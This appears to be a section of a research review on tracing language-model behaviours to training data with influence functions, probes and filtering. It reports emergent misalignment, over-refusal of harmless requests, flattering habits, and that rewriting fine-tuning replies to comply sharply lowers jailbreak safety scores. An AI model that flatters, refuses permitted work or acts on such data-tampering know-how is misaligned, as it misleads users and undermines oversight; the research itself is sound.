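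The subtraction was also necessary for influence estimates, but only for reflexives and words that need a negation. For the other patterns and for facts, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results. Someone tracing an unwanted answer may therefore get better results by also writing the answer they wanted and comparing the two.

### What the misses contain

The misses were often related to the query. For "the boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which also link a pronoun to a boy. For reflexives, such indirect matches became more common as the training text grew. This fits the earlier finding about abstraction, though these models were far smaller.

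For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Some of the top sentences were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to normalising the gradients, which gives a single name in a very short text as much weight as a whole passage.

Some single-entity sentences may have influenced the model's answers, so they shouldn't all count as errors. A model that has often read "Paris" may give it a higher probability as an answer, whether or not the text mentions France. The removed data also included many single-entity sentences, but the precision score counted only those with both names. The study didn't remove the single-entity sentences separately and retrain, so it doesn't show whether they mattered.

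The removals suggest that models don't depend only on text that states a fact. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences got only 261 of these wrong. The second model may have guessed some of the others from related text, since each question offered a list of possible answers. Because the experiment used only one random seed, some of the 261 failures may be due to chance.

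### Influence on a concept

An unwanted behaviour such as flattery can take thousands of forms, and the gradient of any one reply also reflects its topic and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the query's loss with a measure of the behaviour taken from inside the model.

A network's activations are the numbers that one of its layers outputs for a text. Researchers can often find a direction $v$ in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate replies that show the trait from replies that don't. If $a(q,\theta)$ holds the activations for a query, the strength of the trait is $f_v=v^\top a(q,\theta)$, and the influence becomes

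$$I_v(i,q)\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla f_v(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

The minus sign makes the score positive when training on the example strengthened the trait. The inverse Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions ranked training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest. When the influence estimates used a direction for "evil", the top-ranked data concerned oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

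Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They built four training sets that were half harmless and half bad, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. On all four sets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the 10% to 20% of examples that Concept Influence ranked highest could produce a worse-behaved model than training on the whole set.

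It takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples even without estimating the curvature. Kowal and colleagues therefore derive two faster approximations that ignore the curvature and the way the parameters link the two texts. One measures how much further a training reply lies along $v$ than the model's own reply to the same prompt, and takes 142 seconds. The other measures only how far the training reply lies along $v$, and takes 57 seconds.

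The shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the behaviour, as with harmful opinions. They were less reliable when the bad data consisted of wrong solutions to maths problems, and the faster one sometimes failed completely. Wrong solutions don't resemble the behaviour, so finding them requires some estimate of how training on them affects the model.

On ordinary data, the fastest method did best. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The difference is small on a 100-point scale, but it shows that a filter can be useful without estimating influence.

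### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If removing the top-ranked examples changes little, either the ranking is wrong or removal is a weak way to use it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by changing the same examples in different ways.

One study examined whether language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most encouraged this behaviour and the 2.5% that most discouraged it. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its prompts but replaced the replies with ones that either declined to answer or gave an answer. They retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order, and compared the results with models retrained after changing random examples.

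Deleting or doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples moved the behaviour in the intended direction on all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The gains were largest on the two kinds of unanswerable question used as queries.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores on two safety tests, where higher scores indicate a safer model. "Selected" means the examples with the most positive influence on refusal.

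| Change | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deletion | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Replies rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Replies rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the training examples estimated to teach refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. Writing refusals into those examples helped, especially on WildJailbreak. On WildJailbreak, writing compliant replies into random examples did almost as much harm as writing them into selected ones, so someone could make a model less safe without choosing the examples carefully.

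Luo and colleagues warn that the safer model may also refuse too many harmless requests, because its score on XSTest, which tests for such refusals, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. But the compliant version's score also fell to 0.252, so over-refusal can't fully explain the drop.

Rewriting a reply changes the example's gradient completely, so the original influence score doesn't predict the effect of the rewrite. The experiment shows that influence scores can be used to find prompts where new replies have a large effect, but not that the old replies caused the model's behaviour. Deleting the old replies had only a weak effect, which suggests that the model learned much the same behaviour from other examples.

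### When removing data doesn't remove the behaviour

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) looked for the sources of seven habits that appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples. The habits included presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, activations, probes and a language model that judged each document, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

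For most habits, no method did clearly better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents mentioned feelings or concerns together with the word "valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use this wording less. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee checked whether their methods could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and using each method to remove half the mixture.

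| How they chose the removed half | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal, and with 800 answers per model, sampling error alone could explain the difference. This conflicts with Kowal and colleagues, who found that ordinary influence functions reliably reduced emergent misalignment, although they used other models and data. In both studies, methods based on a direction for the behaviour usually did better than influence functions.

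A judge is the obvious choice for finding bad data that is recognisable on sight, such as reckless financial advice. Influence estimates are more useful when nobody would suspect the data, as with the wrong maths solutions, but mistakes in the ranking are also hardest to notice in these cases. It is then essential to compare the effect of removing the highest-ranked examples with the effect of removing random ones.

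The failure on the other habits needs a different explanation, since even the judge couldn't find documents worth removing. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. They suspect that the model had picked up most of the habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had skipped the last stage of that training, which gives the idea some support.

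This suggests a test to run before searching a fine-tuning set for the source of an unwanted behaviour. Researchers can fine-tune the model on an unrelated part of the data and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. If it does, the source is probably in the pretraining data, which is far larger and which outsiders can rarely obtain.
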